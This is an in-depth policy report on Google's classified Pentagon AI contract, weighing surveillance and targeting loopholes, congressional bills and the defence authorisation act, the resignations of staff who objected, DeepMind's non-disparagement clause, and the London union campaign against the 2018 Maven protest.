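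Finding out who owns the phones is easy. A phone that spends every night at one house probably belongs to someone who lives there, and brokers also sell address records. Directive 3000.09 does not bar using Gemini to rank people, because ranking is not a use of force and Gemini is not a weapon.

Google's contract would probably not stop the analyst either, since it says only that mass surveillance "should not" happen and requires Google to help adjust its filters on request. The Pentagon could also deny that protecting a base counts as mass surveillance.

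OpenAI's contract would be a more serious obstacle, because it covers purchased data and uses the words "shall not". But Tillipman warns that the ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance leaves room for argument. The unit could claim that it was looking for attackers and that what it learned about everyone else was incidental. Turner's proposed terms would have ruled out the request more clearly, because they forbade risk scores for anyone not already under investigation on the basis of specific facts.

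The unit would need a judge's approval to listen to someone's calls, but by then it would have examined the movements of 400,000 people. Suppose four of them are dangerous. Even if Gemini ranks all four among the top 400, the other 396 people on the list, or 99% of it, are harmless, and investigators may be watching their homes.

If the port were abroad, most of these protections would not apply to its foreign residents, and the list might go to officers planning air strikes. If an officer chose a name from the list and fired a guided missile, the directive would not require senior review, because the officer would have selected the target. The laws of war would still require the officer to take feasible precautions to verify that the person was a lawful target. How well that protects people depends on how carefully the officer checks Gemini's work.

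### Questions from senators

Warren first wrote to Hegseth on 23 March, while the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic. She argued that an all-lawful-use standard "leaves the door wide open" to abuses of civil liberties and harm to civilians. In her second letter, on 6 July, she complained that the Pentagon had still given Congress no details of its AI contracts except that they allowed lawful operational use on classified systems.

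The July letter contained ten questions. Warren asked for the full contracts with Google and the seven other suppliers, including changes proposed during the negotiations. She also asked whether all eight had accepted the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. The answers would help explain why Google's known terms are weaker than OpenAI's.

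Her questions on surveillance closely match the naval base example. She asked whether the Pentagon buys bulk location data, whether it analyses that data with AI, and whether it uses AI to choose Americans for surveillance. On weapons, she asked how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgement is "appropriate", which AI tools it uses to select targets, and how it checks the tools' accuracy.

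Warren asked Hegseth to answer by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as possible. It is unclear whether he replied. As one senator from the minority party, she could not force him to. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, had also written to Hegseth in June, about the coming changes to Directive 3000.09. About a week later, Gallego told NOTUS that he had received no reply.

### The bills and the defence authorisation act

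The week Google signed its contract, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Several bills followed in early June, mostly from Democrats. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists proposals from Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, and another from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Gillibrand wanted to ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. S. 4682 would require human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons. The Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee on 4 June, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4682 (119th) Legislative Design*.

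Bills like these seldom pass on their own, so their sponsors' best hope was to get them into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress passes every year. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on defence, introduced a bill on 8 June, and two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft NDAA with language that largely followed theirs. The committee's Republican majority had accepted this language, which also included substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill.

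#### What the two versions would do

The Senate draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly explain what that phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Investigators could examine those records after a mistaken strike. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

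Liang notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The committee gave an important role in checking the systems to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

NOTUS reports that the Senate draft would forbid the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. That might prevent a ranking of people by religion or politics, but it less clearly covers a ranking of everyone near a naval base. Liang found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

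The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon and sets a much weaker minimum standard than the Senate draft. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Those procedures could help establish who was to blame for a bad strike.

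Neither version seems to settle how much thought a human decision requires. Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule" because an operator without even a few seconds to think may become a rubber stamp. The rule would be easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" judgement, but five seconds is far too short to check whether a building on a target list has become a school.

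#### Where they stood in December

Both bills ran into trouble over the war in Iran and other disputes that had little to do with AI. In mid-July, Democrats blocked the Senate version to protest the war. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach a contentious voter identification bill, which Senate leaders said they lacked the votes to pass. On 23 July, according to BillTrack50, the Senate withdrew the motion to begin debating its own version.

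Little seems to have changed by the autumn. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still featured material for the House debate, so the two chambers had probably not agreed on a final text.

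The separate AI bills do not appear to have advanced either. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again. Congress has usually finished the defence act in December, so the Senate's AI rules could still become law, but negotiators could also weaken or drop them.

### Contracts or statutes?

Tillipman argues that contracts are the wrong place to settle questions about surveillance and lethal force. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it in private. OpenAI strengthened its terms within days because of a public backlash, without any formal legal review that outsiders know of. A supplier's strongest remedy is to withdraw its model, but that cannot undo past uses. A statute would apply to all suppliers, and Congress would have to debate it in public.

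AI suppliers may also be losing their power to set contract terms. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar "any lawful" requirement. Its draft clause would prevent AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's policies. If the government adopted this widely, suppliers would find it hard to protect people through their contracts.

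The Pentagon considers existing rules sufficient. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the military complies fully with US law and its own policies, and that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is a reasonable position on weapons, because deliberately attacking civilians is a crime whatever software an officer uses, and military lawyers must review new weapons before the Pentagon buys them.

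Policy is also easier than law to update as technology changes. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a new AI policy may be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was not very worried about another revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could set such rules to expire after a year or two, so that it would have to revisit them.

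But military procedure does not always prevent mistakes. The United States bombed the girls' school in Iran after someone had labelled it a military facility, reportedly on the basis of outdated data. Nobody has established whether AI contributed. The case shows that human involvement gives little protection when people act on bad information, and AI can give them many more targets to check. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028, and only those that at least 500 people use in a year, so the most dangerous tool in a small targeting unit might not be covered.

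The Pentagon's case is much weaker on surveillance. An agency can follow every rule and still learn where hundreds of thousands of innocent people sleep, worship and see their doctors. Those people would have trouble challenging this in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Someone named on a classified list has the same difficulty proving that they are on it.

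A statute could close the gap in the law on purchased data, but it would not let outsiders see into a classified network. Congress would still have to rely on inspectors, cleared committee staff and whistleblowers to find violations. A binding clause in Google's contract could have protected some people while Congress debated legislation.

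## May to December 2026: resignations and the union campaign at DeepMind

While Congress debated limits on military AI, Google's employees could put pressure on the company by leaving or organising. Between June and October 2026, at least four people resigned wholly or partly over Google's military contracts. DeepMind staff in London campaigned for a union, and in November two unions asked a government body to help them win recognition from Google.

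### The resignations

Turner left on 9 June, six weeks after Google signed the contract. After the signing, he writes, "I just couldn't do any more work." He had been thinking about leaving since February but believes he would have stayed a few months longer without the contract. People who leave a leading AI laboratory often join a competitor for a large bonus. Turner declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay in July, so it is hard to accuse him of using the contract as cover for taking a better job.

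René Mayrhofer, the director of platform security for Android, also resigned in June and planned to stay until August to work out his notice. He feared that "any lawful purpose" could include mass surveillance of EU citizens, according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He expected Google's products would "likely be used directly against me and mine".

Nobody has reported such a use, so "likely" may be too strong. But Mayrhofer had identified a real gap. Google's public assurances and the known wording of its contract mention only *domestic* mass surveillance, which leaves out Europeans in Europe, and American law lets agencies collect foreigners' messages abroad without an individual court order. Mayrhofer said he didn't blame colleagues who stayed. He had a tenured university post and didn't need Google's salary, but he found it hard to give up the good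 he could still do for Android's security.

Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who had criticised the contract talks to Bloomberg in April, resigned on 20 October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) traces her objections to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, which she learned more about while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. When she returned in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels. She said those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

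The Pentagon contract finally led Liguori to leave. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after it became public, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned. Her objections went beyond the contract. In her resignation letter she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and she called the race to deploy AI agents a terrible idea.

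Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind research scientist who had called the contract's safeguards "weasel words", also resigned in October. People Matters, citing India Today, reports that he had earlier said he was "ashamed" of the agreement. He had stayed at Google for almost six months after the signing and publicly criticised the agreement while still working there.

The BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). It is unclear how many of them objected to the contract. In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over it, Mayrhofer. Others may have done so without saying so publicly, especially if they feared breaking a promise not to criticise the company.

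Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, according to EconoTimes. This could work before a sale, when reviewers can read a proposal and reject it, as they may have done with the drone contest. But it doesn't address Kirsch's complaint that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI afterwards.

### Jeff Dean's departure

Jeff Dean, the chief scientist who Turner had hoped would threaten to resign, left Google in August to found a start-up. No public evidence ties his departure to the Pentagon contract. He had criticised mass surveillance and supported Anthropic in court, so he may well have disliked the deal, but he left more than three months after Google signed it, and people often leave large companies to found start-ups.

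Turner accepts that Dean's motive is unknown, but he added a note to his essay on 5 August saying that Dean had honoured his 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons by leaving, whatever the reason. That is generous, because by Turner's own reading of the pledge, Dean should have left when Google signed, but he stayed for months while the company supplied the Pentagon. Whether he keeps the pledge from now on depends partly on who his start-up sells to.

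Turner's plan had depended on a threat made before the signing, when Pichai could still have changed the terms to keep Dean. A departure in August could badly hurt Google without changing the contract.

### A lifetime ban on criticism

When Liguori resigned, she also made public DeepMind's employment contract for researchers. Its non-disparagement clause forbids them to share negative opinions about the company for life. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reports that Liguori looked into other leading AI laboratories and found none with a clause as restrictive. OpenAI used a similar clause in its exit agreements but dropped it in 2024 after public criticism.

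Liguori told Breese she had always been prepared to be fired, but that a lawsuit from Google would be "different". An engineer with savings can survive losing a job, but losing to Google in court might mean paying damages and the company's legal fees. The clause also affects what outsiders can learn about the contract, since they depend heavily on employees willing to talk.

In early November, London staff complained that their contracts were silencing them (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed its contracts for new recruits, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. The same week, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against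 people who criticise it after leaving.

This was a real concession, though it left the contract wording unchanged. An English court may hold a company to such an assurance if somebody has relied on it, but the company can often withdraw it for the future by giving notice, so an amended contract would be safer. Steinhorn says that by 1 December Google was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively, and credits Liguori's campaign. The reported assurance covers people who have left, so it does less for those who want to criticise Google and keep their jobs.

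### Should staff trust Hassabis?

Kirsch wrote the essay *Trust is not Governance* while he was still at DeepMind. He argues that personal trust in a company's leaders can't replace independent oversight. Turner says he and Kirsch reached this conclusion separately.

Trust is a belief that somebody will make the right decision, while governance restrains or exposes them if they don't. Trusting Hassabis gives an employee little reason to trust Pichai, who can overrule him, or whoever runs DeepMind in ten years. The employee also has few ways to test whether Hassabis deserves that trust, because executives negotiate in private and the Pentagon keeps the results secret.

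Most of the evidence available to Google's staff was discouraging. Hassabis had dropped the weapons ban and then said that nothing had changed. In March 2026, managers assured Turner that Google would refuse "all lawful use" terms. They proved wrong in April, so their assurances, even if honest, were a poor guide to what Pichai would do.

Hassabis first wanted, as he told his biographer, "to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good character. He tried to separate DeepMind from Google under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis then focused on "creating real trust" with Google's leaders. In remarks that Turner quotes, he says he wanted a seat "at the table" so that he could help decide safety issues when they came up.

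This view has considerable merit. Formal boards have a poor record in AI companies. Google set up an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and dissolved it within ten days, after employees objected to some of its members. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in under a week. A trusted insider, by contrast, hears of a proposal early, while it is still easy to change, and can bargain across several issues at once.

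DeepMind's history also seems at first to support him. According to Hassabis, the terms of the 2014 sale ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Despite that formal guarantee, Google now sells Gemini for classified work. But no outsider could enforce or even read the guarantee. Kirsch could answer that it failed because it wasn't *independent*: the only people who could invoke it worked for Google or had sold their company to it.

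An insider's influence is also hard to judge, because outsiders don't see the proposals he stops privately. Hassabis may have contributed to Google's withdrawal from the drone contest, for example, though nobody has reported that he did. Turner's counterexample is the classified contract. If Hassabis argued for a binding limit in it, he failed to get one. If he didn't, his position inside the company didn't help the employees who wanted a limit, which was the issue they cared about most. Either way, the contract is strong evidence against relying on his influence alone, although it doesn't show that a board would have done better.

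The two approaches can also work together. If a review body had found the contract unacceptable, Hassabis could have taken its finding to Pichai as well as his own opinion, and he would have found it more awkward to keep quiet.

Hassabis does support some formal oversight. On 14 July, the day before Turner published his essay, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described Hassabis's proposal for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Most of its board members would be independent. AI companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the United States.

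Such a body would be much harder to ignore, if it had legal backing, than a committee that Google could abolish, so the proposal partly answers Kirsch's argument. But it would test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons, or deceiving people, and would not cover what customers do with models that pass. FINRA works under a government agency, and if the new body did too, it would be unlikely to restrain the Pentagon.

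### From the May vote to the November application

Some DeepMind employees wanted a union as another kind of independent check. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its ban on weapons work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The war in Gaza was another motive. According to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*, one worker told The Guardian that many colleagues had struggled with what they saw as their complicity in the war.

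The Pentagon contract made the campaign more urgent. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 5 May 2026, eight days after Google signed the contract, that staff had voted for what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. The campaigners ran the vote themselves, and it did not oblige Google to do anything.

#### What the staff want

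An opinion article, *Why DeepMind workers are right to unionize over Pentagon AI*, lists three demands: that Google promise not to build technology whose primary purpose is to harm people, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects they find morally objectionable.

The promise about harmful technology has the same weakness as the 2018 AI Principles, because Google could make it and still sell the Pentagon a general-purpose model. Bot Mutiny reports that the organisers also intend to press Google to withdraw from its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries, which would address such sales more directly.

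An ethics body could matter more, depending on its powers. Turner had designed one that could see contracts, delay them briefly and report to staff on how often executives overruled it. If the union won a body that could only give advice in private, Google could ignore it with little consequence.

The right to refuse is the most modest demand and probably the easiest for Google to grant. Steinhorn, who interviewed two anonymous organisers, writes that they want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that could help governments carry out surveillance or kill civilians indiscriminately. An engineer could use this right to stay off a drone-control project, but it would help much less with a general-purpose model. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for both hospitals and the Pentagon, and could avoid military work only by refusing to work on Gemini at all.

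#### The talks fail

Staff, union officials and company representatives met several times to discuss voluntary recognition, in which an employer agrees to bargain with a union. The staff felt afterwards that Google did not take them seriously. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) told WIRED that management had left the matter to its personnel department, which treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman, Tom Hewett, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had communicated openly with employees and unions.

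These accounts may be compatible. Google could have attended every meeting and answered every question politely without ever sending anyone with the authority to discuss military contracts.

On 2 November, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company would let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. This separate concession followed a new law that gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Recruiting members is only a first step, and allowing it did not commit Google to bargain with any union.

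On 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, applied jointly to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles disputes over union recognition. The organisers emailed all UK staff that day to say they wanted collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

### How a union wins recognition by law

Britain has had its current system of compulsory recognition since 2000. A union asks the employer to recognise it for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. If the employer refuses or the talks fail, the union can apply to the committee, which checks that the union has enough members in the unit. The usual minimum has been 10%, though ministers can now lower it. At DeepMind, 10% would be 100 to 120 members. WIRED gave no membership figures.

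The committee also has to decide who belongs to the unit if the two sides can't agree. Bot Mutiny puts the number at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn at 1,200 in the London office. The lower figure may leave out some of the office, but neither source explains the difference. If Google persuaded the committee to add several hundred people from teams where the union has hardly recruited, the organisers would have to win their support in a short campaign, which could affect the result.

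A ballot normally follows. The committee can recognise a union without one if more than half the unit already belongs to it, but the DeepMind unions have asked for a ballot, which suggests they don't have that many members. Until recently a union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, so not voting in effect counted as voting no. Parliament abolished the 40% rule in the Employment Rights Act 2025, so Steinhorn describes the DeepMind vote as a simple contest between yes and no.

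In a unit of 1,200, the old rule would have required 480 yes votes. Under the new rule, 301 are enough if half the staff vote. The organisers still hope for a turnout above 50%. A union that won with the support of a small minority would have the same legal rights, but Google could reasonably doubt that many people would follow it in a dispute.

### What a union could force Google to do

If the unions win, Google must bargain with them as representatives of everyone in the unit, including people who never joined. If the two sides do not agree on how to bargain, the committee can impose a procedure of written claims, replies and meetings, and a court can order Google to follow it. But the law does not require Google to reach an agreement with the unions.

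The law also limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, and a company need not discuss anything else. DeepMind's lawyers therefore have a strong case when they argue, as Steinhorn reports, that employees can't use recognition to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. A union could win the ballot and still have no legal means of making DeepMind negotiate over the Pentagon contract.

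The staff could still try other means, the most powerful of which is a strike. British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if it has balloted its members properly and the strike is part of a "trade dispute", which must be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. A strike to make Google cancel a contract with a foreign army might well fall outside that definition.

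In a closely similar case in 1977, a broadcasting union planned to stop the BBC from transmitting football's FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the staff had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. On that reasoning, DeepMind's staff would be safer striking for a right to refuse military projects than for an end to the Pentagon contract. They couldn't count on this, because the House of Lords later warned that a union can't turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by rewriting it as a contract term.

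The organisers are not currently planning a strike. Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance, but said a strike was not close. Everyone Steinhorn interviewed thought the London staff had unusual bargaining power. Their skills are scarce, DeepMind has had no layoffs for years, and its managers worry about losing people.

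Turner was much more doubtful. He had decided early in 2026 that strikes, sit-ins and even mass resignations of engineers would not change Google's position. His own plan, which relied on Dean, failed too. A union has two advantages over the small coalition of senior staff that he considered and rejected. Pichai could not easily buy off several hundred members, and members can see from a ballot how many others are with them.

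That bargaining power may not last. Organisers told Steinhorn they want a union in place before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. The Pentagon's systems also run in the United States, and Google could move sensitive work from London to American staff, whom a British union would not represent.

#### The opponents, and the ballot to come

Google says it has listened both to employees who want the union and to those who oppose it. The opponents do not appear to have made their case publicly. Some presumably support defence work or would rather deal with their managers themselves. They have a legitimate interest in the result, because a recognised union would negotiate their pay whether or not they wanted it to. According to the organisers, DeepMind at first tried to discourage staff by claiming that unions were undemocratic, even though the union's supporters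 were asking for a vote.

Employees told Steinhorn that management had become more timid since Liguori's disclosures. The vote had not taken place by 1 December, and the committee does not seem to have announced a decision on the application or a date for the ballot. The organisers expected the vote within months. They hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will then copy their method.

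## Why staff stopped a contract in 2018 but not in 2026

DeepMind's staff turned to a union after petitions had failed. In a Communication Workers Union vote at the laboratory in May, 98% backed the bid for recognition, according to union figures in Fortune (2026). In 2018, a petition and about a dozen resignations were enough to make Google give up Project Maven. Current and former employees have offered several explanations for the difference, some of which fit the evidence much better than others.

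### The two protests in numbers

Alphabet (2019) counted 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018, just before the Maven letter became public. Nearly 4,000 people signed that letter, or about 4.7% of the workforce. By the end of March 2026, Alphabet (2026) had 194,668 employees. The 600 who signed the April letter made up 0.3% of them, and the later figure of 1,000 would be 0.5%. The organisers would have needed more than 9,000 signatures to match the 2018 share.

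| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Nearly 4,000 | About 600 on the day, perhaps 1,000 a week later |
| Share of Alphabet's workforce | 4.7% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Known resignations | About a dozen, before Google gave way | At least four, all after Google signed |
| Reported value to Google | $9 million to $15 million | Up to $200 million |
| Time from letter to decision | 58 days | A few hours |

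The $200 million figure comes from Common Dreams, which cites Reuters. It may be the ceiling of the contract Google won in July 2025 rather than the price of the classified work. Either way, both contracts were small for Alphabet. Based on its first-quarter revenue in each year, the company took in $15 million about every hour in 2018 and $200 million about every four hours in 2026.

The 2026 protest was less sudden than it looks from the few hours in the last row. Turner's petition and the open letter with OpenAI staff both date from 26 February, 60 days before Google signed. Employees therefore had about as long to protest as in 2018, but far fewer of them took part.

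Signature counts also don't measure how many employees wanted the contract. The 99.7% who did not sign in April included supporters of defence work, people who were afraid to sign and people who had never heard of the letter. The union's 98% doesn't measure opinion among all staff either, since people who join a union are more likely to want it recognised. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff could separate the different groups of non-signers.

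### Google kept both deals quiet

An anonymous DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that Google had never clearly told staff about the negotiations. That made protest harder, but it does not explain why the outcomes in 2018 and 2026 differed. Google signed up to Maven in September 2017, and word spread among employees only five months later, so they did not stop that contract from being signed either.

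The 2018 protesters' request was easier for Google to grant. The contract they opposed was due to expire, so Google could satisfy many of them by not renewing it, without breaking a commitment to the Pentagon or giving up existing income. In April 2026, Pichai would have had to abandon a finished deal before the signing or end a new contract after it.

### Were employees more afraid for their jobs?

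Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting. She told Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan that technology companies want to redirect money into AI and think it may even replace engineers. Staff who expect to be replaced are less likely to risk their jobs, and managers are less worried about losing them.

Alphabet's headcounts give her some support. Its workforce grew by 22% in the year after March 2018, to 103,459, but by only 5% in the year to March 2026. Total headcount can hide layoffs if a company dismisses people from one team while hiring for another, and one company's hiring is a rough guide to the whole job market. Still, an engineer who resigned in 2018 was leaving an industry whose largest employers were expanding very fast.

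Her explanation doesn't fit AI researchers well. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes them as irreplaceable for now and able to command "billion-dollar compensation packages". Few researchers earn that much, but those at DeepMind could find other work more easily than most of Google's staff could.

Perhaps 6% of the AI division signed the April letter, compared with 0.2% of everyone else at Alphabet. This is what we would expect if fear for their jobs kept people from signing, because employees in the AI division had the safest jobs. Their share was slightly higher than the 4.7% of all staff who signed in 2018, but the 2026 protest had little support in the rest of the company.

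Job security is only one possible reason for that gap. DeepMind staff coordinated the letter, so their colleagues were the most likely to hear of it. DeepMind staff had also built the model Google was selling, and an engineer who works on maps or advertising might have felt less responsible for it.

### Fewer places to organise

According to Laura Nolan, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. Nolan had resigned over Maven, so she presumably heard about the later closures from former colleagues, but her account fits the experience of Turner, who had to recruit signers privately.

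He still collected about 250 signatures in a day or two, which suggests a determined organiser could get round the restrictions inside one laboratory. Doing the same across a company of nearly 200,000 people would be much harder.

Closed forums can't be the whole explanation for why a much smaller share of staff signed than in 2018. The February open letter was on a public website, where any employee who followed the news could find it, but only about 800 Google employees signed, or 0.4% of the workforce, by The Next Web's estimate. Closed forums may still have mattered, because people often make up their minds by arguing with colleagues they know, and a website with a list of names is a poor substitute for that.

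Employees also had no established organisation to rely on. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar staff as largely detached from organised labour. Laura Nolan says they saw little need for it because employers treated them well. In 2018 they managed without a union because they could reach thousands of colleagues quickly. By 2026 they had lost much of that reach, and the unions at DeepMind were still seeking recognition.

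KQED also interviewed Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager who helps run the Tech Workers Coalition. He had kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza began in 2023. Some employees, like Carroll, became more willing to organise in these years, even as the company made it harder.

### The growth of the defence business

The Next Web argues that the 600 or so signers faced a market for classified AI worth tens of billions of dollars, whereas the Maven protesters had to defeat a contract worth a few million. That comparison understates what was at stake in 2018, because Google's sales team had hoped Maven would lead to JEDI, the $10 billion cloud contract. Over ten years, JEDI would have brought in $1 billion a year, about 0.8% of Alphabet's annual revenue at the time.

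The potential contracts were worth more in 2026 than in 2018, but Alphabet had also grown. The Next Web puts the Pentagon's whole 2026 budget for AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion. Winning all of it would have raised Alphabet's revenue by about 3%, and Google's realistic share was far smaller. Two days after the contract, Alphabet reported that Google Cloud had taken in $20.0 billion in the first quarter, 63% more than a year earlier. The reported $200 million is less than the cloud unit takes in each day.

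Income from the Pentagon therefore explains little by itself, and a change in what Google's managers wanted explains more. By April 2026 they had dropped the weapons ban, won a place on the Pentagon's main cloud contract and supplied Gemini to its three million staff. A refusal could have damaged all of that work. In 2018 Google had a much smaller relationship with the Pentagon to protect.

Managers could also see that the business they gave up had grown. The Next Web reports that Palantir's Maven investment has since reached $13 billion. An executive might conclude that the 2018 protest cost Google a lot and did not keep AI out of drone warfare.

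### Willing rivals and the punishment of Anthropic

The presence of rival suppliers can't explain why staff stopped a contract in 2018 but not in 2026. Google could point out in 2026 that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. But the Pentagon also had other suppliers in 2018, as Palantir's takeover of Maven shows, and Google still gave in to its staff.

Signing after OpenAI probably affected how much criticism Google received. Google was the company in the headlines in 2018, but in 2026 OpenAI took most of the blame. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI renegotiated parts of it. The anonymous DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping that people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI and would accept such contracts as "the new normal".

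OpenAI's retreat also shows that pressure could still change a signed Pentagon contract in 2026. OpenAI faced a customer boycott as well as staff dissent, and the boycott may have led it to change the contract. Google's protesters had no comparable support from customers. Many Google users would also find it hard to leave because they depend on the company for email, search and their phones.

The clearest difference between 2018 and 2026 was Anthropic's punishment. No supplier had to fear anything like it when Google gave up Maven. If a similar penalty had cost Alphabet just 1% of its revenue, the loss would have been about $1.1 billion in one quarter. Even at a one-in-five chance, the expected loss would exceed the contract's reported maximum value. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that he thinks fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason so few senior people in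 AI spoke out.

Hegseth's threat against Anthropic may have made Google less willing to change course, but it is probably not the main explanation. Google was reportedly close to accepting "all lawful use" for classified work by 26 February, the day before he carried out the threat, and it had already accepted those terms for unclassified work.

The other reason is that in 2024 Google gave DeepMind's petitioners no meaningful response and dismissed dozens of people after the sit-ins. At that time the weapons ban was still in force, nobody had punished Anthropic, and neither OpenAI nor xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Employees had therefore lost much of their influence at least two years before the classified contract. Causes that predate 2024, such as layoffs, closed forums and Google's return to defence work, explain this loss better than those that began in 2026.

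### A few stars or hundreds of signers

Turner thought Google would fear losing a few hard-to-replace people far more than a large petition. He first thought he might need ten of them, then settled on Jeff Dean alone.

DeepMind's history gives this idea some support. In 2014 its founders turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much as Google's, according to Obsolete, which draws on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Mark Zuckerberg had refused to guarantee oversight by an independent ethics board. Google accepted that condition, along with the ban on military use. The three founders, who had another buyer, thus won stronger promises than thousands of employees did in 2018.

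But Google did not have to keep its word once the founders had sold. The ethics board met in 2015 and never again. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and the founders stayed. This resembles the buying-off Turner feared, although the founders may have had other reasons to stay.

The Maven protest is the best evidence against Turner. Ordinary employees won it, and nobody has reported that a star researcher threatened to leave. But Maven was a small contract that Google could drop easily, so the number of employees protesting may have been enough then and not in 2026. Turner's plan can't settle the question, because we don't know whether Dean made the threat. If he did and Pichai signed anyway, Turner overestimated the power of a single star researcher. If he didn't, nobody has tried Turner's method.

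The two kinds of pressure also reinforce each other. Turner organised his petition partly to show Dean that hundreds of colleagues supported him. A star who resigns alone may look eccentric, but one who speaks for much of the laboratory is harder to dismiss. Offering that person money also doesn't satisfy the others.

### What happens when models do the research

This bargaining power depends on Google needing people to improve its models. Lovely argues in Obsolete that AI workers are near the peak of their influence. Once AI can do AI research, he writes, companies will be able to replace their most expensive employees with computer chips. In May he expected this to happen after 2026, but advised researchers to use their influence while they had it.

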